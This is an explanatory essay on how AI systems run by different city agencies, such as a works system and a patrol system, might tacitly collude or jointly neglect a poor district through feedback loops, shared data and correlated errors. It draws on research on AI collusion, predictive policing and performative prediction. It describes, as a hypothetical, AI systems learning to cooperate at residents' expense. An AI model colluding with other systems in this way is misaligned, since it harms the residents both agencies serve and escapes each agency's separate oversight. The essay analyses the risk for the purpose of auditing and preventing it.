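# Tacit collusion between AI systems run by different public agencies

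## What would count as tacit collusion between public agencies' systems

Tacit collusion is cooperation that harms a third party and that nobody arranged. Economists mostly use the term for firms that keep prices high by watching one another, without agreeing to, and researchers have more recently asked whether learning software can do the same. The question is less familiar for public agencies. A city's works and police departments may each buy or build an AI system for their own work, but both systems act on the same residents and streets and may learn from overlapping records. Together, the systems could cause harm that neither department intended.

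In a hypothetical city, the works department uses a learned system (one that derives its rules from past data) to assign repair crew hours to each district. This works system uses inspection records and service requests, which are residents' reports of problems such as broken street lights, and is scored on the number of requests closed per crew hour. The police department uses another learned system, the patrol system, to assign patrol hours to each district based on recorded incidents and calls. It is scored on the number of incidents found per patrol hour. The departments bought the two systems separately, and the systems have no channel for sending each other messages.

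District H in this city is poor, and its residents under-report problems. A street light there can stay dark for weeks before anyone files a request. Suppose that after two years H receives far fewer crew hours than the state of its streets warrants, and fewer than the works system would have given it if the patrol system had never existed. That is a joint outcome, meaning a result that two or more systems produce together and that none of them would produce alone. The harm could take other forms, such as too many patrols in H alongside too few repairs. Whether the outcome is also collusion depends on how it came about.

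### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and correlation

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They note that collusion in general has no universal definition. The term usually refers to secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or an ethical standard. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

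Explicit collusion in the invented city would mean that the two systems exchanged messages and agreed to neglect H. Under tacit collusion, which needs no messages, each system would keep to a pattern that harms H because of how the other has responded in the past. For instance, the works system might hold its crews back from H because, whenever it has sent them there, patrol hours have tended to shift in a way that lowers its score.

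Mere correlation is weaker than either, because neither system is responding to the other. Both systems may cut their hours in H in the same week because of snow, or neglect H all year because both rely on a population table that undercounts its residents.

Hammond and colleagues write in a note that, according to information theory, two systems' decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the processes that determine them, whether through communication or a common cause. Correlation is necessary but not sufficient for the systems to be working together. An auditor who sees crew hours and patrol hours in H fall together for years therefore has reason to look for a link, but does not yet know what kind it is. The link may look nothing like a message. For example, if crews leave a street dark and officers then record fewer incidents there, information about the works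 decision has reached the patrol system through conditions on the street.

We can separate the cases by imagining that someone manually doubles the patrol hours in H. If the pattern had only a common cause, the works system would leave crew hours unchanged. If crew hours did change, one system's decisions would be affecting the other, but that would not establish tacit collusion, which also requires that the expected reaction kept the pattern in place.

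Hammond and colleagues expect some of these distinctions to become unclear. It is hard to say that a simple trading program intends to collude, and the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI systems that communicate very differently from people. For example, a comment field in a shared work order could, in principle, carry a signal that no clerk would recognise.

### Why the word fits agencies awkwardly

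Classic colluders are rivals who would otherwise compete, and they profit from colluding at their customers' expense. A works department and a police department may compete for budget, but they do not sell competing products or earn a profit. The residents of H are part of the public that both departments exist to serve, rather than customers who could take their business elsewhere.

A deeper mismatch is that people generally want agencies to cooperate. Texas Public Radio's *More than 2,000 calls a day* (2026) describes San Antonio's 311 line, which coordinated damage reports across departments after a tornado. Its director thinks callers should not have to work out which agency handles what. If a public works system sent crews to streets where police officers had just noted broken lights, it would be cooperating with the police, and residents would be glad. "Unwanted" therefore has to refer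 to the cooperation's effects on residents.

A charge of collusion is meaningless without a benchmark to compare the outcome against, and benchmarks are harder to find for public agencies than for markets. Economists can compare a suspicious price with the price that competition would produce, but there is no equivalent for the number of crew hours H should get. One could compare the joint result with what each system would have assigned alone, but a works system running alone would already assign too few hours to a district that under-reports. One could instead use an independent survey of the streets, but someone would have to decide how much a dark street in H counts against a pothole elsewhere.

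Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion applies to public agencies better than the classic market definition does, because it includes agents whose interests complement each other and which are "jointly misaligned". In an agency, the system's score takes the place of profit. Training pushes the works system towards more closed requests per crew hour, much as it pushes a pricing program towards revenue, even though nobody in the works department makes money from it.

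In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified delegation to AI by whether it involves one or several stakeholders and one or several systems. They observed that technical safety work had mostly addressed one stakeholder with one system, and argued that success there would create incentives for more parties to share or copy the technology. Their concern was human extinction, but they also discussed when an institution counts as a single stakeholder. They wrote that it does so only if it is aligned and organised enough internally for an AI system to model it as one person, and they left open when that condition holds. The invented city is a hard case because both departments answer to one mayor, yet each chose its own system and its own score.

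### Three routes to a joint outcome

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it next learns from. A single system can form a loop by itself. For example, crews skip H, residents stop filing requests, need looks lower in the next month's data, and crews skip H again.

Having two systems adds three ways for things to go wrong. Through cross-effects, one system's decisions change the other's data or results, so its errors can feed a second loop, such as the runaway loops that researchers have modelled in policing data. A common cause, such as shared data, a shared vendor or a shared model, can make both systems decide alike without either observing the other. The Dutch SyRI system, for example, pooled several agencies' records to flag possible fraud. In learned accommodation, each system learns from repeated experience to leave in place a pattern that raises both scores at H's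 expense, as pricing algorithms have learned to do in simulated markets.

Only learned accommodation is tacit collusion in the strict sense. Two terms from game theory help distinguish it from similar behaviour. A best response is the action that scores highest for one party, given what the other does. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each party is playing a best response, so neither can gain by changing alone. Suppose crews in H lose time to cable theft when no police are near, and officers find fewer incidents on dark streets. Each system has hours that it must place either in H or elsewhere. The invented scores below give requests closed per crew hour, then incidents found per patrol hour, for those hours.

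| | Patrols in H | Patrols elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Crews in H | 6 and 0.6 | 3 and 0.5 |
| Crews elsewhere | 5 and 0.3 | 5 and 0.5 |

If patrols stay away from H, the works system does better by staying away too, scoring 5 instead of 3. If crews stay away, the patrol system also does better by staying away, scoring 0.5 instead of 0.3. Joint neglect is therefore an equilibrium, and two systems that each adjust only to their own score can stay there indefinitely. This is not collusion, because neither system gains from the neglect: both would score higher if both served H, which is also an equilibrium. It is a failure to cooperate, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately from collusion.

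Tacit collusion would require different scores. Both systems would have to score better by neglecting H together than by serving it. Each would also have to be able to gain in the short term by breaking the pattern, but the other's likely reaction would have to make that gain not worth taking.

### What agencies run today

The example of the invented city assumes that the systems' outputs become decisions. Much public-sector AI only advises staff, and the official counts do not clearly separate systems that advise from systems that decide.

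The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth rate is less certain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% across 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% across 41 agencies. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, largely because it began to list research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community.

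The closest thing to an official line between advising and acting is the "high-impact" label, which covers uses in which AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings counts 445 of these, about 12% of the total, and finds that nearly 60% of all uses with a known stage are still in pilot or pre-deployment. The label probably misses some systems that matter. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because it is often one part of a process that also includes a person. A patrol recommendation that a sergeant approves every morning without changes would raise this difficulty.

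The evidence for states and cities is patchier. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares thirty deployments across the three levels of government, without claiming that they are representative. Some of these systems clearly take action themselves. New York State's unemployment system assigns risk scores to claims and suspends or denies payments, often with no human input at the early stages. At the border, face matching is the default way to verify travellers, and officers step in mainly for errors and appeals. Los Angeles County's homelessness model, by contrast, uses data from several agencies to predict which households are at risk, and the agencies are left to contact them and offer help.

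Eight of Dedyaev's ten municipal cases are systems that mainly support services. None of the cities develops complex systems entirely in-house; they buy from vendors or work with universities and nonprofits. The cases include image analysis for infrastructure inspection and a few law-enforcement tools, which loosely resemble the works system and the patrol system. But Dedyaev analyses each system within a single organisation, and a study designed this way would not detect an effect of one agency's system on another's.

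Cities are also starting to use AI to take residents' reports of problems, which a works system would learn from. Cities can receive many such reports. San Antonio residents made more than 51,600 requests about missed rubbish collection alone between June 2025 and July 2026, according to Texas Public Radio. In Norfolk, Virginia, AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls to the centre that also answers the city's emergency line, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. New York's 311 app now has an AI search, which Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, found frustrating after a sewer backup in his building. If a tool like that discouraged residents of one district more than those of another from reporting problems, the city would record fewer problems there even if the streets had not changed.

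City governments have begun to use AI systems that carry out whole tasks, so far in low-stakes work. ServiceNow's *Raleigh, North Carolina, reduces IT service desk costs by 66%*, a vendor's press release, claims that the city's AI agents resolve nearly half of staff IT requests on their own and will soon connect to the portal for residents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that such agents are appealing partly because they can work across government's separate databases and procedures. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Schmitz and colleagues, points out that public bodies built their oversight around occasional approvals and separate compliance units, which is poorly suited to an agent that runs continuously across departments.

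*How New York City Can Use Large Language Models*, a think-tank brief (Appel, 2026), goes further than the deployments above. It proposes predictive models for problems ranging from reckless driving to sanitation overflow, all using data that city agencies already collect. Police and sanitation work would then come close to sharing a single data supply. None of the deployments above matches the invented city, where two systems both set hours and keep learning from the results.

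### How thin the direct literature is

There appears to be no documented case of learned collusion between public agencies' systems, and the closest research is on other subjects. Hammond and colleagues judged in 2025 that the vast majority of work on AI collusion was either speculative or showed collusive behaviour emerging in simple settings. Their real-world examples come from markets, and they describe existing work on remedies as confined to a narrow range of purely economic settings. They also criticise developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact.

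The division of labour among researchers may partly explain the gap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field; 95.4% were classed as disengaged. AI ethics has long studied injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. The neglect of H needs both kinds of work because it is an unfair allocation of public services that might arise from how learning systems interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make no claim about public agencies, so this explanation is a guess.

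## How two systems influence each other through the same streets and records

The works system and the patrol system can together harm district H through the streets and records they share, even if neither has learned anything about the other. Researchers best understand the simpler case of a single system caught in its own feedback loop.

### One system and its own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a patrol system as an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, a precinct has one officer and two regions, A and B. Red balls represent A, black balls represent B, and the mix of colours is the system's current estimate of how crime is divided between them. Each day the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds another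 ball of the same colour. Ideally the mix would come to match the true division of crime, so that a region with 60% of the crime would get 60% of the patrols.

Suppose crime is equally common in both regions. The mix of balls eventually settles, but usually not at half and half. The final share of red balls is drawn at random from a beta distribution (a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1) whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones, based on old records, the officer will probably keep spending about 90% of days in A. An officer who is in A nine times as often finds about nine crimes there for every one in B, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones.

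If the true rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets practically all of them, because each extra find in B adds a ball to the urn, which leads to more visits and more finds there.

Police also hear about crimes from residents, even in places where no officer is present. Ensign and colleagues call these reported incidents, and those that officers find themselves discovered incidents. They derive the long-run division of patrols for a system that uses both. Accurate reports help a great deal. With equal weight on the two kinds of incident, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example above, close to the 52.4% it should have. But if A's residents report crimes at only half the true rate, the same formula gives A about 30%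 of the patrols instead of the 47.6% it should have. A district like H could therefore end up with too few patrols or too many, depending on how much weight the patrol system gives to reported incidents relative to discovered ones.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Lum and Isaac's 2016 study of drug crime in Oakland. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. When they updated the urn only with discovered incidents, the first district ended up with all the patrols. When they gave reported incidents half the weight, its share ended up closer to 56.7% but was still wrong.

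They correct for this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If the system sends the officer to A on nine days in ten, it should keep only one in ten of the incidents discovered in A and nine in ten of those discovered in B. With equal crime, A would otherwise contribute nine incidents for every one from B; after the correction, the two contribute equally. A police department could do this to the data it feeds into a commercial product without changing the product itself. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a program that models crimes like earthquakes, with each one raising the chance of more nearby. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones hovered around the right ratio but were still noisy.

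The thinning corrects for bias from where officers go, but not for what residents leave out of their reports. Ensign and colleagues assumed that both kinds of incident track true crime rates, and they warn that the correction might not work otherwise.

A real city also has many more than two regions, and crime there changes from month to month. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of Baltimore's crime records, starting in January 2019. They placed simulated officers using either PredPol or hot-spot mapping, an older, simpler method that sends officers where past crimes cluster. One version of the mapping used a month of crime history, and another started from a year of it. They ran each of eight settings 20 times. The settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents'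 reports counted, and whether the records covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of police. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month mapping and in three with the one-year mapping, so the loop doesn't depend on a sophisticated learning method. The direction of the drift was hard to predict. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. The bias could also ease temporarily when new reports drew officers elsewhere, which doesn't happen in the urn model.

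Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crime, gave every neighbourhood the same 40% chance of reporting a crime, and left out any effect of police on crime. They also replaced one allocation method with another instead of running two together. A works system would matter because repairs might change how much crime happens on a street or how willing people are to report it.

Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues let crime reporting rates vary by district. The models used only crimes that victims had reported, but they still predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less. Removing officer-discovered incidents from the data would stop the runaway loop in the urn, but a district like H could still look safer than it is.

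### Two systems that retrain on each other's effects

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing predicted. For example, a crime forecast can change where police officers go, and so which crimes they find. Most research on performative prediction has considered one learner at a time. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several learners whose decisions jointly shape the data each one sees.

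In the invented city, let w be the rule by which the works system assigns crews, and p the rule by which the patrol system assigns officers. The works system looks for the w with the smallest expected loss, where a loss is a score that is better when lower:

minimise E[ℓ(w, z)], where the data z come from the distribution D(w, p).

The patrol system solves a problem of the same form with its own loss and its own data, which also depend on both w and p. Narang and colleagues call such a game separable, because each learner's loss depends only on its own decision and the data. Their examples are commercial or academic, such as mapping apps whose route advice jointly determines the traffic they all measure. The two city systems fit the definition well. The patrol system's score contains no term for crew hours, but a change in crew hours can still alter the incidents it learns from.

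Narang and colleagues study two kinds of equilibrium for such games. In a Nash equilibrium, defined earlier, neither system can gain by changing alone, even after allowing for how the change would alter its own data. A performatively stable equilibrium requires only that each system's rule be the best one for the data that the current pair of rules produces. If both departments retrained on those data, they would get the same rules.

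In the earlier loop, crews skip H and residents stop filing requests. At a performatively stable equilibrium, the low crew hours are the best response to the few requests that remain, but this calculation leaves out the possibility that more crews might encourage more requests. At a Nash equilibrium, the calculation includes that effect, and still no other rule would improve the system's own score.

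When a system changes its rule slightly, its expected loss changes partly because the new rule fits the existing data better or worse, and partly because the new rule changes the data. Performative stability requires only the first effect to be zero, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires the sum of the two to be zero (leaving aside limits on what the system may choose). Departments that only retrain on their latest data ignore the second effect, so if they settle anywhere, it will be at a performatively stable equilibrium. Residents might do badly under either kind of equilibrium. Narang and colleagues leave open how either compares with the best outcome for everyone, which would have to include people who are not players.

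Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data react. Narang and colleagues use three quantities. The first, α, measures how sharply the losses curve upward away from the best rules for fixed data. For each system i, βᵢ measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of its loss, and γᵢ measures how far its data can shift when the joint decision changes. They combine these into

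ρ = √(Σ(βᵢγᵢ/α)²).

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. With ρ at 0.9, a distance of 10 would shrink to at most 9 after one round and about 3.5 after ten. If ρ is 1 or more, there may be no such equilibrium. In a separable game, each department can retrain on its own records without knowing the other's rule or even that the other system exists.

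A city would have trouble checking the condition. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, point out that nobody normally knows how joint decisions translate into data, which makes β impossible to verify. They replace β and γ with a single sensitivity for each system, estimated from how much the slope of its loss changes between rounds of retraining. Retraining then settles if α exceeds the combined sensitivities, and their algorithm adjusts the losses so that it does. They tested the algorithm on games of prediction, crude-oil trade and ride-share pricing. Two departments would have to pool measurements from both systems to use it, and a stable outcome could still be bad for H.

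### A worked example with two equations

A much simpler model shows how two well-behaved systems can misbehave together. Let x be the excess of patrol hours in H over what the district should get, and let y be the shortfall in crew hours. Both systems retrain once a round, perhaps once a month, after which the new values are

x′ = ax + by
y′ = cx + dy.

Here a is the fraction of the patrol system's own error that remains after a round, and d is the same fraction for the works system. The cross-effect b is how much a shortfall in works adds to the next round's excess of patrols, and the cross-effect c is how much an excess of patrols adds to the next round's shortfall in works. All the values below are invented.

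If a and d are both 0.8 and there are no cross-effects, each system returns to normal by itself. An error of 10 hours shrinks to 8 after one round, 6.4 after two, and about 5 after three. An evaluator who tested either system alone would have good reason to approve it.

Broken lights might lead to more recorded crime and so to more patrols, while heavy patrols might discourage residents from contacting the city and so reduce repairs. If these effects make b and c both 0.25, adding the two equations gives x′ + y′ = 1.05(x + y). The total disparity now grows by 5% a round and doubles in about 14 rounds, even though neither system has changed its response to its own errors.

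If the disturbance begins as one unit of excess patrol with no shortfall in works, the excess falls to about 0.65 by the fourth round because part of it is turning into a works shortfall. It then starts to rise and passes its original size in round 15. Someone who audited only the patrol system, and only for the first four rounds, would conclude that it was correcting itself.

The tipping point is easiest to find by following an error around the loop. If one unit of excess patrol persisted, it would build up a works shortfall of c/(1−d). A shortfall of that size, if it persisted, would build up an excess of patrols equal to itself times b/(1−a). The loop feeds itself if more than one unit comes back. When a and d are between 0 and 1 and the cross-effects are not negative, the threshold is therefore

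bc = (1−a)(1−d).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.04. Two cross-effects of 0.25 have a product of 0.0625, which exceeds it. If either cross-effect is zero, the pair can't escalate without limit, however large the other is. The threshold falls quickly when the systems correct themselves more slowly. With a and d at 0.9, it is 0.01, so the product would exceed it if both cross-effects were just above 0.1.

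A pair below the threshold can still do harm. If b and c are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and any single disturbance eventually dies out. But something might add one unit to both x and y in every round. Persistent under-reporting could do this to the works shortfall, and an outdated crime map could do it to the excess of patrols. Without cross-effects, x and y would each settle at 5, since 5 = 0.8 × 5 + 1. With cross-effects, they each settle at 20, since 20 = 0.8 × 20 + 0.15 × 20 + 1. The cross-effects make both disparities four times as large, but an alarm designed to catch runaway growth would not go off.

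The signs of the cross-effects matter as much as their sizes. If b is 0.25 and c is −0.25, a works shortfall still attracts patrols, but extra patrols now lead to more repairs, perhaps because officers report the broken lights that they pass. Disturbances then swing back and forth as they die out. (Opposite signs don't guarantee this in general. With a and d at 0.8, the swings would grow if the product of b and c were more negative than −0.36.)

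| Cross-effects, with a = d = 0.8 | What happens to a single disturbance | Where a constant push of 1 on both leads |
|---|---|---|
| b = c = 0 | Shrinks by 20% a round | x = 5, y = 5 |
| b = c = 0.15 | Ends up shrinking by 5% a round | x = 20, y = 20 |
| b = c = 0.25 | Ends up growing by 5% a round | Growth without limit |
| b = 0.25, c = −0.25 | Swings, shrinking by about 16% a round on average | x ≈ 4.4, y ≈ −0.5 |

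If both cross-effects are negative, the threshold is the same but the pattern is different. Fewer repairs lead to fewer patrols and vice versa, so both departments can end up neglecting H. The same loop could also run the other way and give H a large amount of both services. The earlier table of invented scores had this structure.

Meeting the condition on ρ guarantees that the systems will settle, but systems that don't meet it may settle too. Suppose two systems have no connection and each carries over 80% of its own error. If α and both βs are 1, then ρ is √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13. This does not meet the theorem's condition, yet both systems settle because their errors keep shrinking. A city that found ρ above 1 would have reason to look more closely at its systems, but it would not have shown that they were unstable.

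The two linear equations are best read as describing small departures from normal. No real city follows them for long, because patrol hours can't grow forever, a sergeant may step in, and a system may respond differently to large errors than to small ones. The equations are relevant only to the extent that the effects represented by b and c exist.

### Do repairs change police records?

The best evidence about b comes from an experiment with street lights. In *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019) worked with New York City on 80 public housing developments that the police had picked for their high crime and need for light. They randomly assigned half to receive temporary lighting towers for six months from March 2016, and randomised how many towers each of these got relative to its area. Operational problems with one pair of developments left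 39 in the lit group, which shared 397 towers.

A simple comparison of lit and unlit developments showed a 12% reduction in serious outdoor crime at night, but the standard error was 19 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The well-known results come from comparing lit developments that received different amounts of light. By that comparison, the average amount of extra lighting reduced serious outdoor night-time crime on the grounds by about 59%. When Chalfin and colleagues also counted crimes within two blocks, in case offenders had moved, the reduction was 36%, which they treat as conservative. An average development had only 3.6 serious outdoor night-time crimes in six months. These made up about 11% of all serious crime on the grounds, so the overall reduction in serious crime was about 4%.

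This suggests that b is positive, at least for a patrol system that learns from recorded crime. Lighting is a typical responsibility of a public works agency, and less of it seems to mean more crime at night. In the published version, Chalfin and colleagues also report a large decline in arrests in the developments with more lighting. One might have expected officers to make more arrests where they can see better, and the finding matters because a patrol system might learn mainly from what officers do. Other police records, such as those of minor offences that officers happen to notice, could still rise with more lighting.

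The towers were also much more intrusive than an ordinary repair. Each gave out about 600,000 lumens, and workers came regularly to refuel it, so replacing one failed lamp would presumably have a smaller effect. Chalfin and colleagues checked that their result held when they controlled for police activity, because a shift in patrols could have distorted their estimate of lighting's effect. To study joint outcomes, one would want to measure that shift, but the experiment was not designed to estimate it.

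Vacant lots offer a second, weaker line of evidence. They can add to both departments' records because, according to research cited in *Neighborhood Blighted Property Removal and 311 Calls for Non‐Emergency Services*, they are linked to violence and fear as well as to rubbish and rodents. In Philadelphia, Branas and colleagues cleaned and planted a series of lots over several years, and gun violence fell, according to the evidence review *The Impact of Green Space on Violent Crime in Urban Environments*. The review describes this work as a series of before-and-after studies, which can make a general decline look like an effect of the planting. All twelve studies of gardens and greening in the review pointed towards less crime.

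Another review, *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health*, is less encouraging. It describes one high-quality study that compared greened lots with an untreated lot. Total crimes and gun assaults fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, although people said they felt significantly safer near the greened lots. Together with the lighting experiment, this makes a positive b plausible for some kinds of work and some kinds of crime, but assuming the same for potholes would go beyond this evidence.

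### Do patrols change what residents ask for?

Evidence about c has to start with the requests, because a works system that learns from them inherits their flaws. A street with few requests may have few problems, or it may have residents who rarely report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish these cases by counting duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people there report such problems.

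If reports of a problem arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per day, the average wait before the first one is 1/λ days. Liu and colleagues estimate λ by dividing the number of duplicate reports by the number of days in which duplicates could have arrived, counted from the first report until an inspection, a repair or a fixed cut-off. If five incidents drew a total of three duplicates over a combined 30 days, the rate would be 0.1 per day and the average wait before the first report would be ten days. Their full model also adjusts for the problem's type and seriousness. The method only works for problems that strangers can come across independently, and only if the city keeps its duplicate reports.

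Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. Hazardous trees in poor condition waited an estimated 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers and pavements, the estimated delays were about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some census tracts reported three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster where incomes, population density and the shares of White and college-educated residents were higher. However, the share of residents in poverty had no clear association with reporting when it was the only social measure in the model, so poor districts do not necessarily under-report.

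The city's response added to the gap. The most dangerous tree problems took up to 2 days to resolve in Manhattan and up to 14 in Queens, including the estimated delay before anyone reported them. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them. Under-reporting of this kind would act like the constant push in the two-equation example, adding to the works shortfall in every round whatever the police do.

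For c to differ from zero, patrols would have to change how much residents report. In *Staying out of Sight?*, Lerman and Weaver (2014) used 311 requests to measure how the increased use of stop-and-frisk in disadvantaged neighbourhoods affects residents' engagement with government. People who want to avoid officials might stop calling the city, which would make c positive. But a visible police presence might also convince some residents that the city is paying attention, and they might call more.

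The second possibility has some support from how people think about city services in general. The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025) discusses two studies of Clean Sweep, a long-running programme in Buffalo, New York. It suggests that a rise in calls to 311 and 911 may reflect growing trust instead of worsening conditions, and adds that reporting depends on how responsive residents think the government is. A works system that treats every request as a sign of need would therefore send more crews to a district where residents had just learned to expect good service, and fewer to one where they had given up.

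Researchers have argued more about whether police violence reduces calls to 911, the US emergency number. In 2016, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk studied every crime-related 911 call in Milwaukee around the time the press reported that white officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. They concluded that calls dropped sharply, and the American Sociological Association's *Police Violence Against Unarmed Black Men* presented this as evidence that police misconduct can make cities less safe.

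In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob reanalysed the Milwaukee data and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the last in the dataset, 47 weeks after the story appeared. Without that week, the effect was not statistically significant for either total calls or calls about violent crime. Methods that relied less on the distant weeks found no decline either. In *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accepted that the week deserved scrutiny and that the raw data show no apparent fall after the story. They also pointed to the season, since the story came out in February. The Milwaukee study is therefore weak evidence by itself.

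Calls may fall because people report less or because there is less to report. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2021), in *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, tried to separate the two by dividing 911 calls by the number of gunshots that acoustic sensors detected. In data from eight US cities, they found that this ratio fell sharply after high-profile acts of police brutality. This is better evidence than call counts alone that residents sometimes report less, because the sensors register a shot whether or not anyone calls.

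Officers may also change their behaviour. *Police violence fatalities and trust in communities*, which retested the Milwaukee finding, reports that officers shifted their discretionary work from mainly Black neighbourhoods to other parts of the city. If residents call less and officers also look less, a patrol system would receive fewer incidents reported by residents and fewer found by officers from the same district. The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed would account for the drop in officers' discretionary work there, but not for the drop in residents' calls.

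All of this concerns calls to the police after shocking events, so it is weak evidence about how a routine change in patrol hours affects requests for street repairs. But the two kinds of record overlap. New York has police teams that respond to low-level complaints such as noise and illegal parking, whether residents make them through 911 or 311, according to Vital City's *Revealing Hidden Signals in City Hotline Data*. Where the police use both lines, a loss of trust in one department could affect the other's data through the hotline they share. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and its direction probably differs between neighbourhoods.

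None of these studies measured two learned systems together. They support individual links in the chain, and in most of them people made the allocation decisions. They also measure crimes or calls, whereas b and c measure hours. Estimating b from a 36% fall in some night-time crimes would also require knowing how a particular patrol system converts incidents into hours and how often it retrains. It is therefore unknown whether any real pair of systems is near the threshold. Experiments that switch one system on and off could measure the effects directly.

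### An interaction without strategy

If someone did find a city with positive cross-effects above the threshold, doubling the patrol hours in H by hand would lower crew hours in later rounds. The pattern would therefore be causal, but it would still not be tacit collusion in the strict sense. Neither equation contains a reward, and neither system predicts the other's behavior or limits its own to avoid a reaction. The disparity would keep growing even if the patrol system scored worse in every round, because the loop only requires each system to fit its own latest data. The loop could also continue if one system were replaced by a clerk following a fixed formula.

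## When agencies share data, vendors or models

Even without cross-effects, the works system and the patrol system could both send H too few hours because of an error in a shared source. If both plan from a population table that lists 8,000 people in H when 10,000 live there, each might send a fifth fewer hours than it should.

Shared proxies are harder to spot. A proxy is a variable that stands in for one missing from the data. The works system might use property values and the patrol system might use how often residents change address, though neither has a column for income or ethnicity. Both variables can track poverty, so the two systems could rank the districts in much the same order even if they share no columns.

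The departments might also buy from the same vendor, which may reuse code or training data across its products. Or they might use the same large language model to sort residents' messages by urgency. If that model underrates the urgency of complaints from people who write English as a second language, it will do so for both departments.

### How correlated errors add up

Suppose that two agencies' fraud-detection systems each wrongly flag 10% of honest residents. If their errors are independent, both systems flag 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of honest residents. More generally, if each system wrongly flags a share p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both flag is

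p² + ρp(1−p).

The first term, p², is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The overlap can't exceed p, so correlation can add at most p − p², or p(1−p). ρ is the fraction of that maximum that correlation adds. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation of errors | Both systems flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
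| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In a city with 100,000 honest residents, a correlation of 0.5 means that both systems wrongly flag 5,500 people, compared with 1,000 if their errors were uncorrelated. Each system makes as many errors as before, but the errors fall on fewer people, so the number wrongly flagged at least once drops from 19,000 to 14,500. Whether that is worse depends on how the harms combine. Two letters asking for documents may be little worse than one, but someone who loses housing and unemployment benefits in the same month could lose their home. An agency that audits only its own system would miss the correlation, because its error rate is 10% in every row of the table.

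### Why separating the systems would not help

If the cause is shared, stopping all police data from reaching the works department, or switching off the patrol system, would not keep the works system from sending too few crews to H. Correcting the population table would improve both systems. Tacit collusion, by contrast, should break down if the systems could no longer observe or affect each other, but it might continue after the table was corrected.

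The city could also give the two systems different data or models, so that they are less likely to fail the same residents. This lowers ρ but not p. In the fraud example, full independence would cut the overlap from 5.5% to 1%, but each system would still wrongly flag 10% of honest residents. Diversifying fails if the new source has the same flaws as the old one. Two population tables from different suppliers would both undercount H if both were based on the same census.

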